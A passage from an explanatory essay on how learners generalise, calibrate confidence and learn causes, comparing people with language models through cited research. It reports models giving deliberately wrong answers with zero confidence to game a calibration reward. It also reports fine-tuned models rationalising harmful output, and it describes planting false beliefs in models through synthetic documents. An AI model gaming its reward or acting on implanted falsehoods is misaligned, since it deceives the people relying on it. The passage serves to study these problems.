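If she tolerates an error of 5% and a 1% chance that the method fails, then ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Since ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61, their sum divided by ε is about 370. About a year of mornings is therefore enough to deal with more than a million kinds of morning, nearly all of which she has never seen.

Now suppose she makes no assumption about how the town decides. Any table that assigns "open" or "shut" to each of the 2²⁰ kinds of morning might be right, and there are 2 to the power 2²⁰ such tables. By the formula, about 14.5 million mornings would now be enough, roughly 14 times the number of kinds. Fewer might also be enough, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But she can't learn from her records whether to expect "open" or "shut" on a kind of morning she hasn't seen, because for every table that fits them and has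 "open" in that row, another fits equally well and differs only in having "shut" there. If all kinds of morning are equally common and she guesses on the ones she hasn't seen, she gets her error down to 5% only after seeing 90% of them.

The newcomer could have the same 370 mornings in her notebook in both cases, but she can use them to predict other mornings only in the case where she had already ruled out most of the tables. Generalisation, which is success on cases not met in training, therefore depends on the learner's assumptions as well as her observations. The formula doesn't specify which class of rules she should start with, and its guarantee doesn't apply if the town's real rule is outside her class. The guarantee also covers only mornings drawn from the same mix as the ones she learned from, so she has no guarantee about the first morning after the town changes its list.

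### Cases that have to be memorised

Memorising is still useful for facts that don't follow from any manageable rule. Suppose the town shuts the bridge one day a year for the regatta, and the newcomer has seen this once. She can either remember it as an exception or treat it as a fluke and stick to her rule.

Vitaly Feldman, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), argues that a good learner often has to memorise. On his definition, a learning algorithm memorises the label of a training example if it gets the label right after training on that example but would be unlikely to do so without it. He thinks the main obstacle to accuracy in many data sets is a shortage of examples of rare cases, more than errors in the labels. Such data sets have a few very common kinds of case and a "long tail" of many rare ones. Each rare kind matters little on its own, but together they can make up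 a good part of what the learner will meet. When a rare kind appears only once in training, the learner has only that example to learn it from.

But some of the oddities are mistakes. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation in machine learning, notes that during training a mislabelled example looks statistically the same as a useful rare one. Suppose the newcomer's records include 100 mornings that broke her rule, each of a kind she has met once. If 70 are real exceptions, 30 are recording errors, and all the kinds are equally likely to recur, she will be right about 70 of them if she remembers them all and about 30 if she ignores them and follows her rule. Remembering is the better policy as long as more than half of the oddities are real. How often this holds in practice is less certain, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a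 survey, says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical data sets.

Feldman's argument doesn't contradict the one about truth tables. The newcomer who remembers the regatta assumes that next year's will be like this year's. That is a small generalisation from one case, so she isn't treating every morning as a separate fact. Stored exceptions might also be useful in combination. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a learner which has memorised rare features separately can do better on new combinations of them. A sensible learner therefore wants both rules and a list of exceptions, and has to judge which to apply to a new case.

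### Imitation and reward when the rules change

Developers can train a language model further on examples of good answers, a form of imitation called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or they can use reinforcement learning (RL). In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of training still works when the rules change.

One of their tasks was a card game in which the model has to combine four cards to make 24, using each card once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated this plainly. The other task was finding the way through a city. In training the model gave directions such as "north" and "northeast", and in the test it had to use "left" and "right". Both tasks came in a version with text only and a version with images. Chu and colleagues first gave a model with 11 billion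 parameters some imitation training, and then continued with either more imitation or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing power. Success under the changed rules was as follows:

| Task | Starting point | More imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
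| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes. The collapse after imitation is much more striking than the gain from reinforcement learning, which was only three or four percentage points in the card game. Reinforcement learning also depended on the right amount of imitation beforehand. When Chu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage in the card game, the model rambled so much that reinforcement learning made no progress. When they started from a model that had been trained to imitate for too long, it couldn't recover and kept playing by the old rule.

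Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied why imitation fails, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models learned Sokoban with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", then had to use other names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. After ordinary imitation training, their success rate with the new names was zero. Lin and colleagues then built a fake test, in which the prompt asked for the new names but the scoring accepted only the old ones. Success rose to about 90%, which showed that the models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instruction to use the new names.

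That is roughly what one should expect from the training data. If a king is worth 10 in every example, then "a king is worth 10" and "a king is worth whatever the prompt says" fit the examples equally well, and nothing in the data favours the rule that the developers wanted. Lin and colleagues changed the data by giving the moves random names in each example. They also tried examples that showed worked reasoning instead of just the answer. These are the Sokoban success rates for one of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B:

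| Training | Original puzzle | Moves renamed as numbers | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Worked reasoning | 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Worked reasoning, varied names | 1 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Varied names fixed the trouble with instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, for which the models needed examples of how to work out an answer. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test, although the other model, Llama, did better after reinforcement learning on the five-card version of the card game.

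Later work has found that generalisation also depends on how long a model is trained and how capable it is to begin with. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models to imitate long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved greatly at mathematics but little elsewhere, and had got worse at some things. After eight passes, it scored 63% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 44% before training. Even worked solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the science score to 53%, probably because the model picked up habits such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end. Weaker models given the same data mostly learned to write at length. The trained models also became more likely to produce harmful content, after reasoning their way to an excuse for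 it.

The improvement with repetition resembles an older finding known as grokking. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In one case the network got nearly all the training entries right within a thousand steps, but took close to a million to do equally well on entries it hadn't seen. Neel Nanda and colleagues later analysed a similar network and found that it had gradually built a real method for addition, based on trigonometry, while it still did badly on entries it hadn't seen. These were tiny networks on artificial tasks, and they don't show that a model will come to understand what it has memorised if it trains for long enough. Ren and colleagues found that very aggressive training eventually made their models worse, even at mathematics.

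The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning usually trains a model on many attempts at each problem, while imitation experiments often use one. When they trained the imitating model on as many attempts as the reinforcement learning model, about 138,000, it did about as well on reasoning outside mathematics. Larger data sets contained more of the unusual solution methods, and the models used these methods to solve new problems. This is a little like Feldman's long tail, except that the rare items are methods, which can apply to many cases.

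So "imitation memorises" is too simple as a general claim. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also suggests that poor generalisation may come from bad training conditions. But the experiments in which imitation generalised well also relied on reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their worked reasoning from a model that had already learned each task by reinforcement, and the best mixture in Hou and colleagues' experiments took 90% of its examples from such a model. A model can apparently learn methods as well as answers by imitation, provided that somebody has already found the methods and written them out. All the models were fairly small, so the exact figures may not hold for the leading systems of 2026.

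### Beliefs that developers implant

A model can also acquire a new belief from documents, which raises the question of how firmly that belief is connected to its other beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Believe It or Not*, using beliefs they knew to be false. One was that the standard temperature for baking a cake is 450°F, when it is really 350°F. To give Llama 3.3 70B this belief, they had another model write tens of thousands of documents, such as textbook passages and news articles, from a world in which 450°F was standard. They then trained Llama on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text.

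Their measure of belief depth has three parts. The first, generality, is whether the model uses the belief in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The second, robustness, is whether the belief survives scrutiny. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the belief over four turns. The third is whether the model's internal activity looks the same for the implanted claim as for claims it learned normally.

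Training on documents did well on all three measures for most of the 24 false claims. Telling a model in its prompt that cakes bake at 450°F also affected its answers to related questions, but the model tended to drop the claim under pressure. Longer reasoning didn't help the trained models reject the false claims. One model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

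The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The internal evidence is also less clear-cut. A standard detector of true and false statements usually classed the implanted claims as true, but a detector trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods caught most of them, missing mainly plausible claims about recent events. Slocum and colleagues caution that such a detector might be picking up some quirk of the artificial documents, so a detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claims.

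In Plato's terms, the model's belief that cakes should be baked at 450°F is well tied down, but it is false. The documents gave the model reasons for 450°F and consequences of it, and Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the documents did much to make the belief general. The belief might even pass the regrowth test, since the model could rebuild it from the false claims around it. So the depth of a belief isn't a sign of good judgement. The gravity case suggests that it might help to have plenty of other knowledge to compare a claim with, as the model did in physics. It had less to compare the cake claim with, and it couldn't test the claim by baking.

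A belief can pass these tests and still not affect later learning as expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted a belief that conflicted with an association the model already had, and the old association still seemed to govern how the model generalised from further training.

Implanting a falsehood can also damage a model's discernment. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real or fictional, and compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups. Small models became worse at telling the groups apart after each was trained on documents about one false fact. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the damage.

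## Learning how confident to be

The models that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F kept that belief under pressure, which would have been good if the belief were true. How firmly an agent should hold a belief depends on how likely it is to be true, and the agent can partly learn this from its own track record. Each time the newcomer in the river town estimates the probability that the bridge will be open and then walks there, she learns something about the bridge and a little about how accurate her estimates are.

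### Calibration, accuracy and resolution

The newcomer is calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. For example, 70% of the claims she holds at 70% should turn out true. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes how psychologists measure this. They ask someone for a long series of forecasts, such as the probability that she will win each hand of cards, and sort the forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%. Then they plot how often the event happened in each bin against the forecast probability. The closer the points are to the diagonal, the better calibrated she is.

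Learning how confident to be takes many forecasts. If the newcomer is perfectly calibrated and gives a 70% chance on 20 evenings that the bridge will be open the next morning, she should expect it to be open on 14 of those mornings, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. With 100 such evenings, the range is still about 61 to 79.

Calibration is different from accuracy. Someone who gets 60% of her answers right and claims 60% confidence is calibrated, while someone who gets 90% right and claims to be certain is not. A third property, resolution, is how far a person's forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from the cases where it doesn't, so it is related to discernment.

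Suppose the bridge is open on half the mornings in spring, and every evening two neighbours forecast the chance that it will be open the next morning. The first always says 50%. The second says 90% on half the evenings and 10% on the others, and the bridge turns out to be open on 90% of the mornings after a 90% forecast and 10% of the mornings after a 10% forecast. Both neighbours are calibrated, but only the second helps someone decide whether to leave early for the ferry.

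The Brier score shows the difference. It is the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first neighbour scores 0.25 every time. The second scores 0.01 nine times out of ten and 0.81 the other time, for an average of 0.09.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, explain the standard way of splitting this score in two. Put all the mornings with the same forecast into one group. The calibration score is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and how often the event happened in that group. The refinement score is the average variance inside the groups, and the two add up to the Brier score. The refinement score is itself the variance of the event overall (0.25 for something that happens half the time) minus the variance of the groups' frequencies around the overall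 rate. That last quantity is the resolution, so

Brier score = calibration error + overall variance − resolution.

Here are the two neighbours with two others added:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Overall variance | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, correctly | 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Says 60% or 40% on the same evenings | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
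| Always says 70% | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.29 |

The neighbour who says 60% or 40% sorts the mornings as well as the best forecaster, but she isn't confident enough. Anyone who kept a record of her forecasts could learn to read her 60% as 90% and do as well as the best forecaster. The neighbour who always says 70% doesn't distinguish one morning from another, so correcting him only brings his score to 0.25.

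### Why honesty gets the best score

If the newcomer knows that someone will score her, she might wonder whether to shade her forecasts. Let p be her actual credence and q the number she states. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on what she states, and the first is zero only when q = p, so she does best by stating her actual credence. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. If her credence is 0.7, her expected score is 0.21 when she states 0.7, 0.25 when she states 0.5, and 0.30 when she states 1.

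Many reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. Suppose her penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. With a credence of 0.7, her expected penalty would be 0.42 if she reported it honestly and 0.30 if she claimed certainty. A learner trained on that score would become overconfident even if its feedback were perfect.

Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which is −ln of the probability she gave to what happened. The penalty is 4.6 for giving 1% to something that happens and infinite for giving it 0%, whereas the Brier score is never more than 1. The choice between the two rules is mostly a matter of preference for a person making forecasts, but it matters a great deal for training language models.

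### A Bayesian's opinion of herself

Suppose the newcomer has coherent credences, conditionalises on everything she learns, and sees how each forecast turned out before she makes the next. The statistician Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that she must then be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. The result also applies beyond the usual bins, to mornings picked out by any rule that uses only what she knows the evening before, such as "Sundays after rain when I said about 70%". If the rule picks out infinitely many mornings, she must give credence 1 to the claim that her average forecast on them and the actual frequency will converge.

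The proof uses the difference between each outcome and her forecast, which we can call the surprise. Given what she knew the evening before, she expected the surprise to be zero on average, because otherwise she would have made a different forecast. So, according to her own beliefs, the average surprise will shrink towards zero as the forecasts accumulate, much as the share of heads from a fair coin settles towards a half.

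This shows only that she can't coherently doubt that she will be calibrated, not that she will be, which Dawid found disturbing. He considers a forecaster who names a temperature each day that she thinks tomorrow's maximum in Denver is equally likely to be above or below. Even if 80% of days turn out hotter than the temperature she named, year after year, a coherent forecaster must still give even odds that the next day will. In practice, forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one would give that possibility some credence. Dawid thought that a person should treat her own opinions as tentatively as she would treat a computer program for medical diagnosis, and correct them when they fail. But correcting them (by reading her own "30%" as "20%", say) is incoherent, since she had already taken her record into account when she arrived at 30%.

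In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but thought that its forecaster was very unlike any real one. She would have to list in advance everything she might ever learn, including meteorological theories that nobody has thought of yet, and decide how much each would change her beliefs, which no human can do. If Kadane is right, a real forecaster with a bad record has good reason to suspect that she did this badly, and to correct for it.

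Dawid also says that a forecaster will in fact be calibrated when her prior credences cover a family of hypotheses that includes the true one. Suppose the newcomer treats every morning as a toss of the same coin with unknown bias, and starts with all biases equally likely. After the bridge has been open on r of n mornings, her forecast that it will be open the next morning is (r + 1)/(n + 2), so after 30 out of 50 she says about 60%. As long as the overall frequency settles down, she will look calibrated. But if open mornings come in runs, her forecasts will be too low after an open morning and too high after a closed one. She would have to check those two groups of mornings separately to notice.

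### Calibration without knowledge

A second theorem raises a more serious problem for calibration. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the sequence of events and the forecaster picks a method. Suppose a spiteful bridge-keeper hears the newcomer's forecast each evening of whether the bridge will be open. He opens it whenever she gives that less than a 50% chance, and shuts it otherwise. If she can't randomise, she will be badly miscalibrated whatever method she uses. If she can, she can get her forecasts as close as she likes to the actual frequencies, on any sequence.

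A later review, *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), gives a short proof. The number of days is fixed, and the forecaster can choose only from a grid of forecasts such as 0%, 1%, 2% and so on. If she knew the odds Nature was using, but not the outcomes, she could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest point on the grid, and be very nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It implies that if she can guarantee a result when she knows Nature's mixture of strategies, she has a randomised strategy that guarantees the same result without knowing it. The bridge-keeper can still know her method, but he has to decide before he learns whether tonight's random draw gave a forecast of 49% or 51%, so he can't tailor his decision to her forecast.

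The forecaster in this theorem doesn't need to know anything about bridges or weather. Foster and Vohra write in the review that the test can't distinguish her from someone who knows the true probabilities.

The examiner could make the test harder by checking calibration separately on even days, on days after rain, or on any other set of days that the forecaster might have neglected. This helps with simple frauds such as always saying 50%, but Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra later showed that a randomising forecaster can simultaneously pass all the checks that a computer program could carry out. Sandroni then proved more generally that if a test gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and nearly always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, some randomising method with no knowledge at all will nearly always pass it too.

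So being calibrated isn't good evidence of judgement, though being miscalibrated is still evidence that something is wrong. For example, someone who gives an event a 70% chance every day, when it happens on only half of days, is making a mistake anyone can identify.

Foster and Hart conclude that examiners should judge experts by the Brier score, because the randomising trick doesn't improve the refinement part of that score. If rain is an independent 50% chance every day, no method gets below 0.25 in the long run. If rain nearly always comes for exactly two days at a time, a forecaster can do much better, but only by noticing this pattern. The Brier score can compare forecasters on the same events, but it doesn't provide a pass mark, since 0.2 might be excellent for coups and terrible for sunrises.

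Foster and Hart also show how a miscalibrated forecaster can improve her score without losing what she knows. Before announcing a forecast of 70%, she looks up the earlier evenings when she was going to say 70%, and instead announces how often the bridge was open on the following mornings. If it was open on 40% of them, she says 40%. For any sequence of events, this lowers her Brier score by at least her original calibration error, minus a margin that shrinks to zero over time. Dawid had worried that nobody could guarantee that an incoherent correction of this kind would do better than leaving the forecasts alone, and Foster and Hart's result provides roughly that guarantee. The corrected forecasts can still be miscalibrated. Foster and Hart give a second, randomised procedure that lowers the Brier score by at least as much and also guarantees calibration, but it involves more than looking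 up old frequencies.

### How people learn it

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people who learn how confident to be. They make the same kind of forecast every day and see the result the next. Dawid cites 1977 work in which Murphy and Winkler found that experienced forecasters are well calibrated on the whole.

Pundits are the usual contrast to meteorologists. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Someone who has to wait ten years to find out whether a forecast was right gets very little practice. But pundits and meteorologists differ in more than feedback. Meteorologists have good physical models, and a pundit probably gets more attention for a bold forecast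 than for a sound one.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, provides better evidence because it was an experiment. It entered a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, and gave randomly chosen volunteers a short course in probability. The course taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's across the four years. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19, which is a small gain, but the paper also reported that the course took less than an hour. An earlier paper from the project, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), found that training improved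 resolution as well as calibration. The gain in resolution is more impressive, because a person can be calibrated while knowing very little.

### Rewarding a model for knowing how likely it is to be right

Language models can also learn from a score how confident to be. When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, they usually give it 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same score as a confident proof, and sounding sure doesn't lower the score.

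Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and change the reward to

1[correct] − (q − 1[correct])²

where 1[correct] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as

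p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the model gets its highest expected reward, p², by stating q = p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If one candidate answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and another has a 0.3 chance, the model's expected reward with honest confidence is 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

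It might seem that any proper scoring rule would do here, but log loss doesn't. With log loss in place of the squared term, a model that states its honest confidence expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, and at p = 0 it is 0. A model with an even chance of being right therefore scores higher if it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence. Giving its best answer with honest confidence scores higher only when p is above about 0.65. Giving more weight to correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the log penalty has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with a proper scoring rule if, at every stated confidence, being wrong instead of right never reduces the penalty by more than the reward for a correct answer. The Brier score just meets this condition, because the reduction is at most 1,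 which equals that reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins.

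| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's errors of 0.37 and 0.46 equal the shares of questions it got wrong, as they would if it always claimed to be certain.

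As Foster and Vohra's theorem suggests, a model can reach a calibration error of 0.03 without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could get an error of zero by saying "62%" to everything. Its Brier score would be about 0.235. RLCR's score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and lower is better, so the model learned its average success rate and also a modest ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Damani and colleagues measured that ability directly, as the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. It was 0.69 after RLCR and 0.50, no better than guessing, after ordinary training.

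When the researchers ignored the ordinary model's stated confidence and used the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers, these separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR did (0.72), but they were far too high as probabilities of being right. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty barely helped, reducing its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still only 0.09 when the prompt told it to skip that reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

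An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) address this second problem in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* by training a model to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence, such as tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia at 30%. On a set of medical cases, its three suggestions contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate tries by a model trained with RLCR. However, its first suggestion was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model.

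### Rewards that a model can game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models really do exploit a badly designed reward. They compared a range of rewards on three small models and four sets of questions. These are the accuracies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing:

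| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier score (as in RLCR) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and Brier score counted double | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log loss | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When trained with the Brier score alone, the model learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which is perfect calibration in a narrow sense. A weather forecaster can't do this because she doesn't control whether it rains, but a model that answers questions chooses the answer on which its confidence is scored. Rewarding correctness removes this incentive if the reward is large enough. When the Brier score has twice the weight of correctness, a real attempt with accurate confidence has a negative expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below one half. With this weighting,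 the model gave up more often on harder questions, sometimes replying only "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

The damage varied a lot with the questions. Combining log loss with a correctness reward hardly affected accuracy on the original HotpotQA, but reduced it to nearly zero on a set of hard mathematics problems. Tan and colleagues saw no sign of the problem when they gave log loss a much smaller weight, so that a deliberately wrong answer earned more reward than a real attempt only when the attempt had less than about a 1.3% chance of being correct.

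Rewards that all favor honest reports of confidence can still penalize errors differently. Some penalize being overconfident by 20 points more than being underconfident by the same amount, and models trained on those were mostly less overconfident. A developer who knows which mistake is worse could choose a reward accordingly. However, one of the rewards that discourage overconfidence more strongly led to much lower accuracy on the hard mathematics problems than the others did, even though in theory it gives the model no reason to answer badly. When the paragraph with the facts is missing, "unknown" may be the best answer, but if the reward counts it as wrong, the model learns to guess with low confidence instead.

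### Forecasting real events

Questions about the future are a stricter test, because nobody can look up the answer. They are also noisier, since a single outcome doesn't show whether a 30% forecast was right. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines from before each outcome. They reported that its forecasts were at least as accurate as those of OpenAI's much larger o1, and much better calibrated.

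They had to change a detail of the training method, and Damani and colleagues then adopted the same change. The usual method has the model try each question many times, subtracts the group's average reward from each try's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's tries cluster around 60%. With the Brier score, the upward push on the forecast when the event happens is proportional to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the downward push when it doesn't is proportional to 0.6. Weighted by how often each occurs, that is 0.28 up against 0.18 down, so the forecast rises until it reaches 70%, where the two balance. Dividing by the spread makes every push the same size. Upward pushes then outnumber downward ones 70 to 30 wherever the forecast stands, and the model drifts towards certainty. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec,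 2025) reports this overconfidence in experiments. A proper scoring rule is therefore not enough if the training method distorts the score.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing comparison of people and models that uses only questions still open when the forecasts are submitted. In October 2025, superforecasters, the people with the best records in earlier tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model had a score of 0.101. A linear extrapolation of the models' progress up to then had them matching superforecasters in late 2026, give or take about a year. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 0.02 gap is probably a poor guide to the present one.

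## What acting adds to watching

A forecaster can become well calibrated about rain just by watching the sky and checking her forecasts against the weather. The newcomer in the river town can also act. She can walk to the bridge, question people, and change things to see what happens. Acting lets her settle questions about causes that watching would leave open. It also lets her choose which cases to look at, so she needs fewer of them.

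### Reading the needle and pushing it

Suppose a barometer hangs in the landlord's hall. Air pressure is low on 30% of days, it rains on 80% of those days and on 10% of the others, and the needle follows the pressure exactly. If the newcomer finds the needle low, her credence in rain should be 0.8. If she opens the case and pushes the needle down herself, she learns nothing about the pressure and does nothing to change it. Her credence should then stay at the overall rate, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

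P(rain | needle low) = 0.80

P(rain | do(needle low)) = 0.31

The "do" stands for an intervention, which means setting a variable oneself rather than observing its value. The needle is normally evidence about the pressure because the pressure moves it, so it stops being evidence when she moves it with her finger.

She already knew how a barometer works. A red flag on the quay is harder, because she doesn't know what it has to do with the bridge. Here is how often she has seen each combination:

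| | Bridge shut | Bridge open |
|---|---|---|
| Flag up | 24% | 6% |
| Flag down | 7% | 63% |

The bridge is shut on 80% of the mornings when the flag is up. Maybe the bridge-keeper sees the flag and shuts the bridge. Maybe a boy sees that the bridge is shut and puts up the flag. Or maybe high water makes the harbour office put up the flag and, separately, makes the keeper shut the bridge. With suitable numbers, all three explanations predict exactly the percentages in the table. The likelihood ratio between any two is then 1 every morning, so another thousand mornings of watching wouldn't change her odds.

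She could learn more by putting up the flag herself, on mornings that she picks by tossing a coin. If the keeper follows the flag, he will shut the bridge on 80% of those mornings. If either of the other two stories is true, he will shut it on 31%, as usual. The coin matters because if she put up the flag whenever the river looked high, the water would again influence both the flag and the bridge. To decide between the other two stories, she would have to shut the bridge and watch the flag. The flag will go up 77% of the time if the boy follows the bridge, and 30% of the time if the water influences both.

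Watching can sometimes settle a causal question. If the flag always goes up an hour before the bridge shuts, the boy isn't reacting to the closure. If she also records the height of the water, she can compare mornings with the same height and see whether the flag still makes a difference. But this comparison works only if she has recorded every common cause that matters, and she can't determine that from her records.

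The same trouble comes up with sources. If the landlord and the woman at the bakery always agree, they may both have looked at the bridge, or she may be repeating him. The newcomer could tell the landlord a harmless piece of news that nobody else knows and see whether the woman repeats it.

### Choosing the question

Suppose the keeper shuts the bridge when the river passes a certain height, on a scale from 0 to 1, and will say what he would do at any height the newcomer names. She asks about 0.5. If he would keep the bridge open, she asks about 0.75, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so after ten questions it is 1/1024 wide. Machine learning researchers call this method active learning. If she can only watch, on mornings when the height is random, she knows only that the threshold lies between the highest river she has seen with the bridge open and the lowest she has seen with it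 shut. After m mornings this gap is about 2/m on average, so she needs about 2,000 mornings to get it down to 1/1000.

How much she gains by asking questions depends on the kind of rule she is trying to learn. When she assumed that the town shuts the bridge if any of certain signs is present, and had 20 candidate signs, watching about 370 mornings was enough to learn a good rule. If she could ask the keeper about imaginary mornings with only one sign present, 20 questions would give her the exact rule. But if the town might be using any table, each answer covers only one kind of morning. Covering 90% of the roughly one million kinds would take about 2.4 million random mornings or 940,000 chosen questions, which are fewer only because she never asks about the same kind twice.

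Noise also reduces the gain from choosing questions. If the keeper gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, at random, she can ask each of her ten questions nine times and go with the majority. That takes 90 questions, and the chance that any of the ten majorities is wrong is just under 1%. The problem is worse if his answers become more random as her questions approach the threshold. Suppose that, at a distance Δ from the threshold, his probability of answering correctly is only about Δ above one half. She then needs roughly 1/Δ² answers to detect the difference from chance, which is a million when Δ is 1/1000, even if she chooses her questions. A learner who receives random mornings needs about a billion, because only about one in a thousand falls close enough to the threshold to help.

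### What a test is worth

The expected value of information is how much better an agent expects to do by acting after a test than by acting now. The agent should take a test only if this gain is greater than what it loses by taking the test.

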